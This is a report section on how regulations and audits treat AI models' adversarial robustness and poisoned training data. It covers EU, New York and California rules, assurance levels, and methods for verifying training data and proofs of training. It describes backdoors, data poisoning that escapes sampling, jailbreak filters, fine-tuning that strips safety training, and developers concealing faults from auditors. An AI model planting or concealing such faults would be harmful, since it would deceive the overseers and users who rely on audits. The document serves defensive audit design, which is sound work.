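Tests with planted faults measure what auditors can find when they look for a particular fault. In practice, auditors mostly look for what a law, standard or contract requires them to find. Few of these require anyone to attack the model or check its training data for tampering, and those that come close to requiring this don't specify a method.

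### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act addresses both faults more explicitly than most laws. Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, which include software that judges people's creditworthiness, so it would cover the invented loan classifier if the lender were in Europe. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, lists data poisoning, the poisoning of ready-made model components, and adversarial examples. Developers must take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" these attacks, but only "where appropriate".

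Article 15 does not prescribe a test, a limit on the size of input changes or a minimum robust accuracy, so two image classifiers with 44 and 74 per cent accuracy under the same attack could both comply. The developer has to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article does not require the same for robustness. A bank that bought the loan classifier might learn from the instructions that it errs on 8 per cent of applications, but not how easily an applicant could flip a decision.

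The article also separates accidents from attacks. One paragraph requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and the next requires resilience against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes non-adversarial from adversarial causes of unintended outputs, and notes that either can affect the model, its inputs or its training data. Noise and fog tests help assess the first requirement, but a good score on them is little evidence that a system meets the second.

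*Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns Article 15 of the EU AI Act into a checklist that includes some yes-or-no questions. One is whether the developer has completed and recorded robustness tests "under difficult or imperfect conditions". A developer can truthfully answer yes even if the system failed the tests or the tests involved no attacker.

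Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the developer of a credit-scoring system assesses its own compliance, without an outside body. An honest lender has good reason to look for records that a supplier's employee has poisoned. But if a company like Snoogle, which planted a backdoor in a bank's loan classifier, sold such a system under its own name, it would assess the system's security itself.

Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The developer's procedures for all three must cover where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned it, and whether it contains biases or gaps. These requirements would apply to the supplier who recorded defaulted loans to seasonal workers as repaid. However, the article does not require developers to collect test data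 from a separate source. A developer could also check the data carefully for bias and errors without considering that someone might have planted records on purpose.

### Postponed dates and missing standards

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, postponed them. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The loan classifier would probably count as stand-alone.

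One reason for the delay is the late preparation of harmonised standards, technical documents that spell out how to meet the Act's general requirements. A developer who follows one can presume that its system complies with the requirements the standard covers. The Omnibus cites the late standards, along with delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures, as reasons why compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Until the standards exist, each developer has to decide for itself which attacks to test and what result is good enough.

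Some international standards and guidance already exist, but they set no pass mark either:

- ISO/IEC 24029 concerns the robustness of neural networks. Its first part surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways of assessing robustness. The second explains how to use formal methods, which can prove that a network's output stays the same within a stated range of inputs.
- NIST AI 100-2, the attack taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, defines the attacks and describes ways to reduce the risk. It is voluntary, and its main use to an auditor is as a list from which to choose a threat model.
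- ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation handles its AI risks. Certification covers the organisation, not the behaviour of a particular model.

A lender with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could still have a backdoor in its loan classifier, because the certification auditor wouldn't search the training data for bad records. The auditor would check that the lender assesses its risks, assigns people to deal with them and reviews whether its procedures work. If the lender had identified poisoning as a risk, the auditor could ask what it was doing about it. These checks can still help, since a lender that documents its data suppliers can trace a bad record later.

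The lack of a general pass mark is reasonable, because any single required figure for robust accuracy would be arbitrary for most systems. A limit on input changes that suits small photographs, for example, has no meaning for a loan form. A standard can still specify how to choose a threat model and what to report, which would at least make two developers' results comparable.

### Where EU law does require adversarial testing

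Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes once the computing used in training exceeds $10^{25}$ operations. Developers must evaluate these models using state-of-the-art methods, and conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the postponement for high-risk systems does not affect them.

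The developer can do this testing itself, and Article 55 doesn't set a computing budget or the number of people involved. Those choices can decide the result, as Nasr and colleagues showed when their adaptive attacks beat defences that had withstood nearly every attack on a fixed list. A regulator could argue that a fixed list is no longer state of the art, but would have to do so case by case because the article doesn't settle the question.

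The Act requires much less of these developers for training data, where they have to publish a summary of the content used for training. The summary may help an auditor identify which websites or collections to worry about, but it couldn't reveal 250 poisoned documents among many millions.

Another part of the Omnibus comes closer to a threat model. It adds a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The ban includes systems whose developer did not intend such use, if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate. According to the accompanying explanation, developers should consider "reasonably foreseeable circumvention of the preventive measures without significant technical modification". So a safeguard has to withstand a user who rewords a request, though perhaps not one who retrains the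 model. Testing only ordinary requests would not show this. The text does not set a maximum failure rate for safeguards.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, by contrast, specifies a calculation. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants for jobs or promotions must have had an independent auditor check it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary. For tools that select people, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, then divides it by the highest rate in the same category. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median. The summary must include the ratios, but the law sets no minimum for them.

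Suppose a tool selects 1,000 of 4,000 women and 1,800 of 6,000 men. The selection rates are 25 and 30 per cent, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.833. If five more women are selected because their applications contain a backdoor's trigger, the ratio rises to 0.838 and the tool looks very slightly fairer.

The auditor can calculate these ratios from records of past decisions, without submitting any applications to the tool. This requires less access than even a black-box audit. An auditor can therefore comply with Local Law 144 without doing adversarial testing or inspecting training data.

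The EU's Omnibus also lets more organisations, including companies that use a high-risk system they did not develop, process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect bias. These companies may be able to compare groups using recorded ethnicity, which the auditors of Upstart's loan model did not have.

### California's rules for auditors

California's rules concern AI auditors more than the tests they run. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a way to certify independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes SB 813 as requiring enough technical expertise to review AI models for safety risks, and AB 1405 as setting standards of independence, transparency and integrity, but mentions no particular test in describing either law.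 According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the state must publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the registry by 1 December 2027.

An earlier law, SB 53, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law relies on these companies to design their own risk-management practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Each company can decide whether to test for poisoning and adaptive attacks, and the public can read its decision.

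Newsom's order also asked state agencies, advised by experts, to recommend stronger rules by mid-November. The resulting 85-page plan would change more than the two new laws do. The Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the state should set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report, adds that licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures, have "sufficient access" to the models and give regulators unredacted findings.

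If legislators adopt this, the verifiers will largely decide whether to use adaptive attacks. Whether they can also look for poisoned data depends on what "sufficient access" means. With only the finished model and all its weights, they could run a trigger scanner but not screen the training documents. Independent checks during training might let them see the data while the developer is still assembling it, when a bad source is easiest to remove.

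Newsom's AI plan has no legal force yet. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. It also describes a proposal for state officials to consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that AI companies no longer choose their own. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that one aim of the plan is to ensure that auditors assess risks accurately and do not engage in regulatory theatre. Licensing auditors and assigning their work would help keep them honest, but would not show how often honest auditors miss a backdoor.

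### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes four layers of controls and audits: internal controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board of directors.

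Under the accord described in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, an outside auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The answer depends on what the company intended its safeguards to do, and two auditors could both do what the accord asks with very different tests. Suppose a filter is supposed to block 500 known jailbreaks. One auditor might try all 500, see the filter block every one, and truthfully report that it operates as intended. Another might hire skilled people to get past the filter and find that they succeed within a day.

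The accord thus leaves adversarial testing to the auditor and the company. Its four layers cover monitoring models during training but don't mention the training data. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, though the companies are to meet regularly to establish standards.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises it for not saying who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. Two companies could keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and she would benefit from stricter requirements of the kind she proposes. But the omission is plain from the text.

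Desai also mentions a new product from the US accountants' institute AICPA and the company AIUC. It combines SOC 2, a standard type of report on a company's security controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Testing every quarter deals with one weakness of an annual audit, since both the system and the known attacks change between visits. How much the tests could find would still depend on who designs the attacks and how hard they try.

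### Embedded evaluators

OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further than the accord and promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic has said that the evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and can watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. In principle, this is the best chance an outsider has had to look for poisoned training data at a leading laboratory, because it could include both white-box and outside-the-box access. However, the published terms don't require evaluators to look for poisoned data.

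The first firm is Accenture, which Anthropic will pay. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least 1 billion dollars in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

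Krywko reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators could publish their findings, but the company would keep the right to redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary. It could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The right to redact matters more for training data than for most subjects, because developers commonly treat the make-up of their training data as a trade secret, and details of a successful poisoning attack would be security-sensitive. A reader might learn that an evaluator had found a problem with a data source without learning which source, or which other models had used it.

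Krywko also quotes two sceptics who work in the field they criticise. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors mainly need access to people, because nobody can do much with a million documents. He also worries that auditors with a desk and a badge at the company will befriend the staff and find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor who directs a consultancy, calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". The need for access and the risk of capture conflict, because an engineer can tell an evaluator in ten minutes which data supplier nobody has checked, but is more likely to do so if she knows and trusts the evaluator.

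The table shows how these rules and arrangements treat the two kinds of test.

| Rule or arrangement | Adversarial testing | Inspection of training data |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Protective measures where appropriate, no set test | Measures against poisoning where appropriate |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Absent | Developer must look for errors, gaps and bias |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Required, developer may do it | Absent |
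| New York Local Law 144 | Absent | Absent |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Depends on the company's risk assessment | Depends on the company's risk assessment |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Methods, no pass mark | Absent |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Describes attacks, no pass mark | Describes attacks, no pass mark |
| California SB 53 | Developer decides | Developer decides |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No particular test in the state's description | No particular test in the state's description |
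| California's November plan (not law) | Independent testing required, verifiers design it | Depends on the access granted |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Left to auditor and company | Absent |
| Embedded evaluators (voluntary) | Left to evaluator and company | Possible, not required |

### What outside assessors do now

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes three purposes of outside assessment in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). An assessor can confirm the developer's own tests, examine the same safety claims with different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. The Forum calls the second purpose robustness and includes adversarial testing under it.

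"Robust" therefore has at least three meanings. In the Forum's report, a safety conclusion is robust if it holds up under another method of evaluation. In Article 15, a system is robust if it copes with errors and faults. In research on adversarial examples, a model is robust if no permitted change to an input makes it fail. A buyer who reads that a model passed a robustness assessment needs to ask which meaning the assessor used.

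The Forum suggests that confirmation alone may be enough for models well below the thresholds at which companies consider them dangerous. An assessor can confirm a result by rerunning the developer's tests, which can uncover scoring mistakes or show that small changes in wording alter the result. But an assessor who uses identical prompts cannot find a backdoor that those prompts missed.

Assessors usually don't rerun everything, because of the cost. The Forum reports that they more often focus on results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. This is a sensible way to catch an understated capability but a poor way to find a backdoor, because a competent attacker makes sure that the ordinary results are unremarkable.

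Another kind of confirmation, which the Forum calls holistic review, could do more. The reviewer checks the developer's argument from test results to safety claims for weak steps and unstated assumptions. She might notice, for example, that the developer concluded no trigger exists because random prompts revealed none. She wouldn't find the backdoor, but she could stop the developer from claiming to have ruled one out.

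The Forum adds that few organisations can do this kind of work and that a lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. Its account describes practices that member companies use or have considered, so it cannot show how common any of them is.

Individual assessments can be narrow too. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recently examined whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. Tom's Guide reports that METR explicitly did not assess whether the model's behaviour follows its intended goals and constraints, so the result is not evidence about hidden behaviour. METR did the work without pay and disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

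Assessors may also hold back to protect their access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, the state legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they have to be careful if they want to be let back in. These accounts are first-hand or nearly so, but they don't show whether the pressure has ever changed a finding. It more likely affects what auditors attempt, because asking for the training data or spending a month trying to get past a new safeguard is more troublesome for a laboratory than rerunning a benchmark.

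### The case for narrower audits

New York's law on hiring audits was a response to discrimination, which can affect thousands of applicants without anyone intending harm. The ratios it requires are easy to calculate and check, and they reveal large differences between groups. An audit that answers this one question well is more useful than a broader one that reaches no conclusions, and it would be unfair to criticise it for missing backdoors it was not required to look for.

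Cost strengthens this argument. Suppose a regulator can pay for 100 weeks of expert work. Comparing approval rates takes two weeks per lender, and a serious search for a backdoor takes 20, so the regulator can compare rates at 50 lenders or search for backdoors at five. If 10 per cent of lenders have a large disparity and the comparison finds 95 per cent of these, it will find about 4.8 on average. If 1 per cent of lenders have a backdoor and the search finds half of them, it will find 0.025 on average, or one for every 40 budgets of this size. These figures are invented, but they would have to be very different for the backdoor search to be the better choice for ordinary lenders. For a model that controls weapons or a power grid, the search might be justified even if it were much less likely to find a backdoor.

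The argument is weaker for adversarial perturbations because it depends on the fault being rare, and they can fool nearly all image classifiers trained in the ordinary way. An auditor of a face-recognition system can therefore assume that someone could fool it, and needs to find out only how easily and whether anyone would have a reason to.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told the reporters of the Jefferson Public Radio story that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess a system just to comply with the law. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong requirements can prevent tests that companies run only for show. Both could be right, about different tests. The law fixes how to calculate the ratio of selection rates, so an auditor gets the correct figure even with minimal effort. In adversarial testing, minimal effort makes a model look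 robust because weak attacks fail. A law that merely requires such testing may therefore produce many reports that systems are robust but little information about whether they are.

Desai, whose firm sells audits, warns that if only large developers can afford them, much of the market will go unaudited.

A narrow audit is useful only if readers know how narrow it is. Few people would take the selection rates in New York's published summaries as proof that nobody can manipulate the audited tool. A report that a company's safety controls "are operating as intended" is much easier to misread.

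## Proposals for stronger audits: access, training records and continuous checks

Most proposals for stronger audits would let auditors see more of the system. Others would have developers keep training records that outsiders can check, or would make an audit's findings lapse when the system changes.

### What query access misses

Casper and colleagues argue that even a skilled auditor will miss too much if she can only send queries. There are too many possible inputs to try, and she cannot test the parts of a system separately. Suppose a chatbot consists of a language model and a filter. The model gives harmful answers to 5 per cent of the auditor's attack prompts, and the filter blocks 98 per cent of those answers. In 1,000 prompts she sees about one failure, and she cannot tell whether the model is safe or the filter is blocking its harmful answers. With the filter switched off, she would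 see about 50 failures, and she could then attack the filter by itself.

Query tests can also mislead. A developer who knows the tests can correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor who changes one field at a time to find the reason for a decision may pick the wrong cause, and a language model's explanations of its own answers tend not to match how it reached them. Even when a query test exposes a failure, it gives the developer little help in fixing it, because training on the failed examples may not remove the fault that caused them.

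An auditor who has a model's weights can use gradients to search for adversarial inputs. Casper and colleagues point out that many black-box attacks are white-box attacks computed on an open model and then tried on a closed one, so an auditor without the weights is often using a weaker version of the same method. An auditor with the weights can also attack the model's activations instead of its input. This helps most with language models, because activations, unlike words, can be changed in tiny steps. Casper and colleagues expect such attacks to expose some faults, including backdoors, that are hard to trigger through the input. But an altered activation may not correspond to any text a user could type, so a successful attack of this kind suggests a fault without proving that a user could trigger it.

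By fine-tuning a model, auditors can find out what it can still do once it stops refusing requests. Researchers have almost entirely undone the safety training of large language models by fine-tuning them on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who tries this learns what would happen if the weights leaked, or if customers could fine-tune the model themselves.

With access to the training data, an auditor can look for the causes of a model's flaws. Researchers who examined widely used public datasets found hateful content and child abuse material that earlier users had overlooked. The developer's internal test results also help, because the auditor can focus on what the developer did not test.

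### A practitioner's reply

Cathy O'Neil, whose company does black-box audits, responded to the paper in a 2024 post on her blog mathbabe, *Black box auditing is fine*. She rejects each of the paper's five criticisms of black-box methods.

She rejects the complaint that auditors have to guess which inputs matter, saying that she instead uses all the historical data she can get, which shows how the system treated real people. This is better evidence than any set of invented applications for a question such as whether a lender approves fewer women. But historical data contains only what people have already submitted, so it cannot include an attack that nobody has tried. A successful attack would appear in it as an ordinary approved loan.

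O'Neil accepts that black-box auditors cannot study components separately, but says that an audit should determine whether something is going wrong, not where. That is reasonable once the failure is visible. In the chatbot example, however, the filter hides the failures, so an auditor who cannot switch it off may not find the problem at all.

Casper and colleagues also warn that a system can pass tests for discrimination even though its reasoning is flawed. O'Neil accepts this if the system consistently passes a whole battery of tests. Her argument is again a good one for discrimination, since the system's decisions harm applicants and its reasoning does not. Backdoors are different because attackers design them so that the system will pass consistently.

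Both sides agree that black-box methods of explaining models are unreliable. Casper and colleagues want better tools, while O'Neil thinks explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense and that auditors should measure harm instead. This dispute matters little here, because an auditor can find an adversarial input or a forged record without explaining the model. O'Neil also argues that engineers should do the repairs. Auditors who are also paid to fix problems have a reason to find the ones they can fix. This is a sound argument for keeping the two jobs apart, but it does not establish how much access an auditor needs to find a fault.

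O'Neil's view holds for how a system has treated people so far, but Casper and colleagues are right about what someone could make it do. They also disagree less than their titles suggest, because O'Neil relies on historical data that an outsider who can only send queries does not have. She gets it from the company, sometimes because a regulator insists on it. *Access Denied* (2025), which is about data for quantitative audits, cites earlier work that calls insufficient access the main vulnerability of algorithm auditing. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that competition is making companies more secretive, which increases the demand for black-box methods despite their limits.

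The extra access helps more with some faults than others. In AuditBench, the best tools needed no access to the model's internals. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites a finding that white-box detectors of deception did only slightly better than black-box ones, and it proposes measuring how much additional data and computing power help an auditor at each level of access. An auditor who has the weights gains little without the budget to run attacks on them.

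### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose labeling audits of the leading AI companies with one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how much to trust the result. They give the cost estimates in the table "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Length | Main access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries, output probabilities, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
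| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, safety documents, staff interviews, parts of the training data | Negligence, cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas not sampled, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access, training data, continuous monitoring | Most concealment, major undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring or hardware, collusion | Several million dollars a year |
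| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new evasion methods, unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of highly capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Auditors have already carried out some assessments at AAL-1. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of the year. They considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. AAL-4 is modeled on the verification of arms-control treaties, where each side assumes that the other will cheat if it can.

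Brundage and colleagues do not rate the levels against adversarial perturbations or poisoned data. The next table is inferred from the access each level provides. It covers a classifier that small input changes can fool and a language model trained on a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned.

| Level | Fragile classifier | Poisoned collection |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Probably found if it has no defences, since output probabilities can guide an attack | Almost certainly missed |
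| AAL-2 | Probably found even behind a defence, since auditors can remove it | Probably missed, although the sample may contain poisoned documents |
| AAL-3 | Found, and measured with gradient-based and adaptive attacks | Better chance, from screening all the data and scanning the weights |
| AAL-4 | As AAL-3 | As AAL-3, unless the company hid the documents, which auditors might then discover |

At AAL-2, if the auditors receive a random 1 per cent of the documents, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the 250 poisoned documents is $1 - 0.99^{250}$, or about 92 per cent. But the auditors would still have to recognise it, and the screen in the earlier example would flag about 10,000 clean documents in this sample along with two or three poisoned ones.

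The extra effort at AAL-4, compared with AAL-3, goes into catching a company that lies, which makes neither fault easier to find. An honest developer may have a fragile classifier, or training data that includes poisoned text a stranger put on the web, and know no more about the fault than the auditor. The levels are therefore a poor guide to how well an audit detects faults the company has not noticed, though they are a good guide to how well it guards against deception by the company.

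### Signed data and training transcripts

An auditor who receives a dataset needs to know that it is the one the developer used. A hash function can help by turning a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same one. If the invented lender's data supplier signs the fingerprint of its loan records, the lender can later detect any alteration and prove who supplied the file. The lender can sign its model in the same way, so that a customer can check that the deployed model is the audited one.

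A signature can be valid even when the signed data is false, as when the supplier's employee adds 420 invented loans to the file before the supplier signs it. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want auditable records of where data came from, alongside filters that look for poisoned content. They also want secure infrastructure, tests of the finished model and monitoring during use, and they consider all of these significantly underdeveloped.

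Signed files also don't show whether the data produced the model. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) use the term "proof of training data" for a protocol that does. The trainer gives the verifier a transcript containing the data, the code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. The verifier should almost always accept an honest transcript and almost always reject one that names the wrong dataset. The verifier could check a transcript by repeating the whole training run, but a government that did this for every developer would need as much computing power as all of them combined.

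Their cheaper method begins before training. The trainer computes a random seed from the data,

$$s = H\big(H(d_1),\, H(d_2),\, \ldots,\, H(d_a),\, s_{\text{rand}}\big),$$

where $H$ is a hash function, the $d_i$ are the training examples and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the trainer later claims a dataset that differs by one character, the claimed order will be completely different from the order in which the model really saw the data.

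The verifier can detect the real order because models briefly memorise what they have just seen. For an example $d$ and weights $W$, Choi and colleagues measure

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out examples} - \text{loss on } d.$$

On average, a model's memorization of a training example $d$ is highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on $d$, and then it fades. The verifier checks a small sample of examples from each stretch of training. If the peaks are missing or in the wrong place, someone has forged the training transcript. The verifier also looks for unusually large jumps between checkpoints and repeats the training for those stretches.

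With a sample of 1 per cent, the new tests needed 1.3 per cent of the computing power used in training, not counting any repeated stretches. In experiments on a language model with 124 million parameters, they detected transcripts that joined two training runs or contained invented checkpoints. They could also detect when the trainer had skipped as little as 5 per cent of the declared data.

Undeclared additions are harder to detect, because the verifier cannot test for memorisation of examples she doesn't have. In one experiment the researchers added computer code amounting to 5 per cent of one of the 18 stretches of training. The weights moved suspiciously far, and repeating that stretch confirmed the addition. But 5 per cent of one stretch is about 0.28 per cent of the whole run, roughly 80 times the share that 250 poisoned documents made up in the training data of Souly and colleagues'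 600-million-parameter model. Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet spot small additions or inserted backdoors. It also does not work for reinforcement learning, where the data is generated during training.

When a verifier repeats a stretch of training, hardware introduces small random differences, so the verifier has to allow some tolerance. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) notes that an attacker can exploit this tolerance, and proposes fixing the random choices so that the trainer and the verifier get exactly the same result.

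Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record every training step instead of occasional checkpoints. Their software fingerprints the weights before and after each step, hashes the data, and adds both records to a signed chain that breaks if anyone edits it later. It also repeats a random 1 per cent of the steps to check that the declared data produces the declared change in the weights. If undeclared documents affected 250 steps, the chance of repeating at least one of those steps is about 92 per cent, but it falls to about 10 per cent if they affected only ten.

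Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. It detected undeclared additions, omissions and substitutions with near certainty at the amounts that earlier studies had found sufficient for poisoning, while the statistical test of Choi and colleagues could not reliably detect additions. At 2 billion parameters, the system increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%. The practical version depends on what Liu and Sharma call an engineering assumption, that the trainer cannot forge or modify disguised software running on its own machines. A well-funded trainer would have a strong incentive to attack that software.

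Methods for verifying training records can show that a developer used only the declared data, but not that the data is clean, so a model with a perfect record can still be poisoned. These methods work best against an insider who adds documents during training. They do nothing to stop an outsider whose poisoned documents the developer collected, declared and signed in good faith. After an incident, an investigator who has identified a bad document can use the records to check which models were trained on it.

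### Proofs of training and the source of randomness

A trainer who is unwilling to show anyone the data or weights can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince an auditor that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. The trainer first publishes a commitment to the data and weights, which keeps them hidden but prevents the trainer from swapping them later, and then proves statements about them.

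Such proofs differ in what they establish. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), some systems prove that every training step followed the agreed procedure on the committed data. Others prove only that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chose, which takes much less computation because the amount doesn't grow with the length of training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) takes the second approach for language models. This kind of proof stops a developer from lying about a test score, but the score has all the weaknesses of an ordinary test score, including the failure to detect rare triggers.

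*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a more flexible scheme called ZkAudit. The developer commits to the data and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that data. Auditors can later ask for the result of any computation on the data or the weights. An auditor could therefore screen for poisoned records in data she never sees, but she would have to judge the flagged records without reading them or persuade the developer to reveal them.

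Proving every training step takes a lot of computation. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) explains that gradients, the optimiser's stored values and random sampling all add to what must be proved. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second per update for a network of 10 million parameters, and they consider such methods usually too slow to be practical. Proofs are more promising for smaller models. *ZKBoost* (2026) develops proofs of training for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees and suits tabular data such as loan records.

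A proof of training must also cover the random numbers, because a dishonest trainer can plant the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues by tampering with these alone. A verifier who repeats the training from the same starting values will find nothing wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies. The verifier can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them jointly, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest. The formal definition of a proof of training in *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) also requires the trainer to commit to the training randomness, along with the data and the model.

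Choi and colleagues' seed would probably stop Snoogle too, although they designed it for another purpose. Snoogle can try about four billion values of $s_{\text{rand}}$, but it cannot choose the hash function's output, and a pattern spread over thousands of random weights would practically never appear by chance. Liu and Sharma's system gives the verifier the starting weights, but if Snoogle had supplied those weights, the verifier would still need to know how Snoogle had drawn them.

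Verified training works best when a customer specifies everything and hires a company only for its computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a customer who also relies on the company's expertise is much harder to protect. If the company designs the training procedure, a proof that it followed the procedure gives the customer little assurance.

A proof of honest training also doesn't show that the model resists attack. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) gives a way to verify robustness for one simple kind of classifier. Its training algorithm produces models with a special structure, and an efficient checker always rejects an input if a permitted change could alter the model's answer. Under certain complexity assumptions, the customer can let an untrusted company do all the training and still verify robustness, but the model has to belong to a restricted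 class.

### A combined audit of the loan classifier

These proposals work better together for the hypothetical lender than for a large language model, because the lender's classifier is small and its data can be checked against real-world facts. The procedure and numbers below are illustrative.

The auditors first write a threat model with the lender. They consider the two attackers described earlier: the applicant who adjusts her form and the supplier's employee who adds records. They exclude the lender's own engineers and record the exclusion.

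In some fields of a loan application, the applicant has so few options that auditors can test them all. Suppose she can choose the last two digits of the loan amount and any of 20 job descriptions that would all be true of her. That makes 2,000 versions of her form. The auditors take 400 past loans that defaulted and that the classifier would have refused, and run all 2,000 versions of each through the classifier, 800,000 in total. If 12 of the 400 have a version that gets approved, the lender knows that about 3 per cent of such applicants could get through by changing those two fields. The auditors can also certify that no allowed change to those fields would get any of the other 388 approved.

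Auditors can't try every combination of all 30 fields, so they use adaptive attacks to test larger changes. They report the resources used, for example two specialists working for three weeks with the weights and source code, so that readers can judge whether a real attacker would use more.

To check where the data came from, the auditors verify the supplier's signature and compare a random sample of records with bank statements. This comparison exposes invented loans because banks have no trace of them, but web text can't be checked this way. If 420 of the 210,000 records are invented, a sample of 1,500 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If the attacker needs only 42 invented records, the chance drops to about 26 per cent. The auditors should therefore retrain the classifier with different numbers of invented loans, find the smallest number that can plant a backdoor, and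 choose the sample size accordingly.

Auditors can also repeat the whole training run, which Choi and colleagues ruled out for large models. The auditors choose the random seed, the lender trains the classifier, and the auditors train it again with the same data, software and settings. If the weights match, the lender used the declared data and did not tamper with the random numbers.

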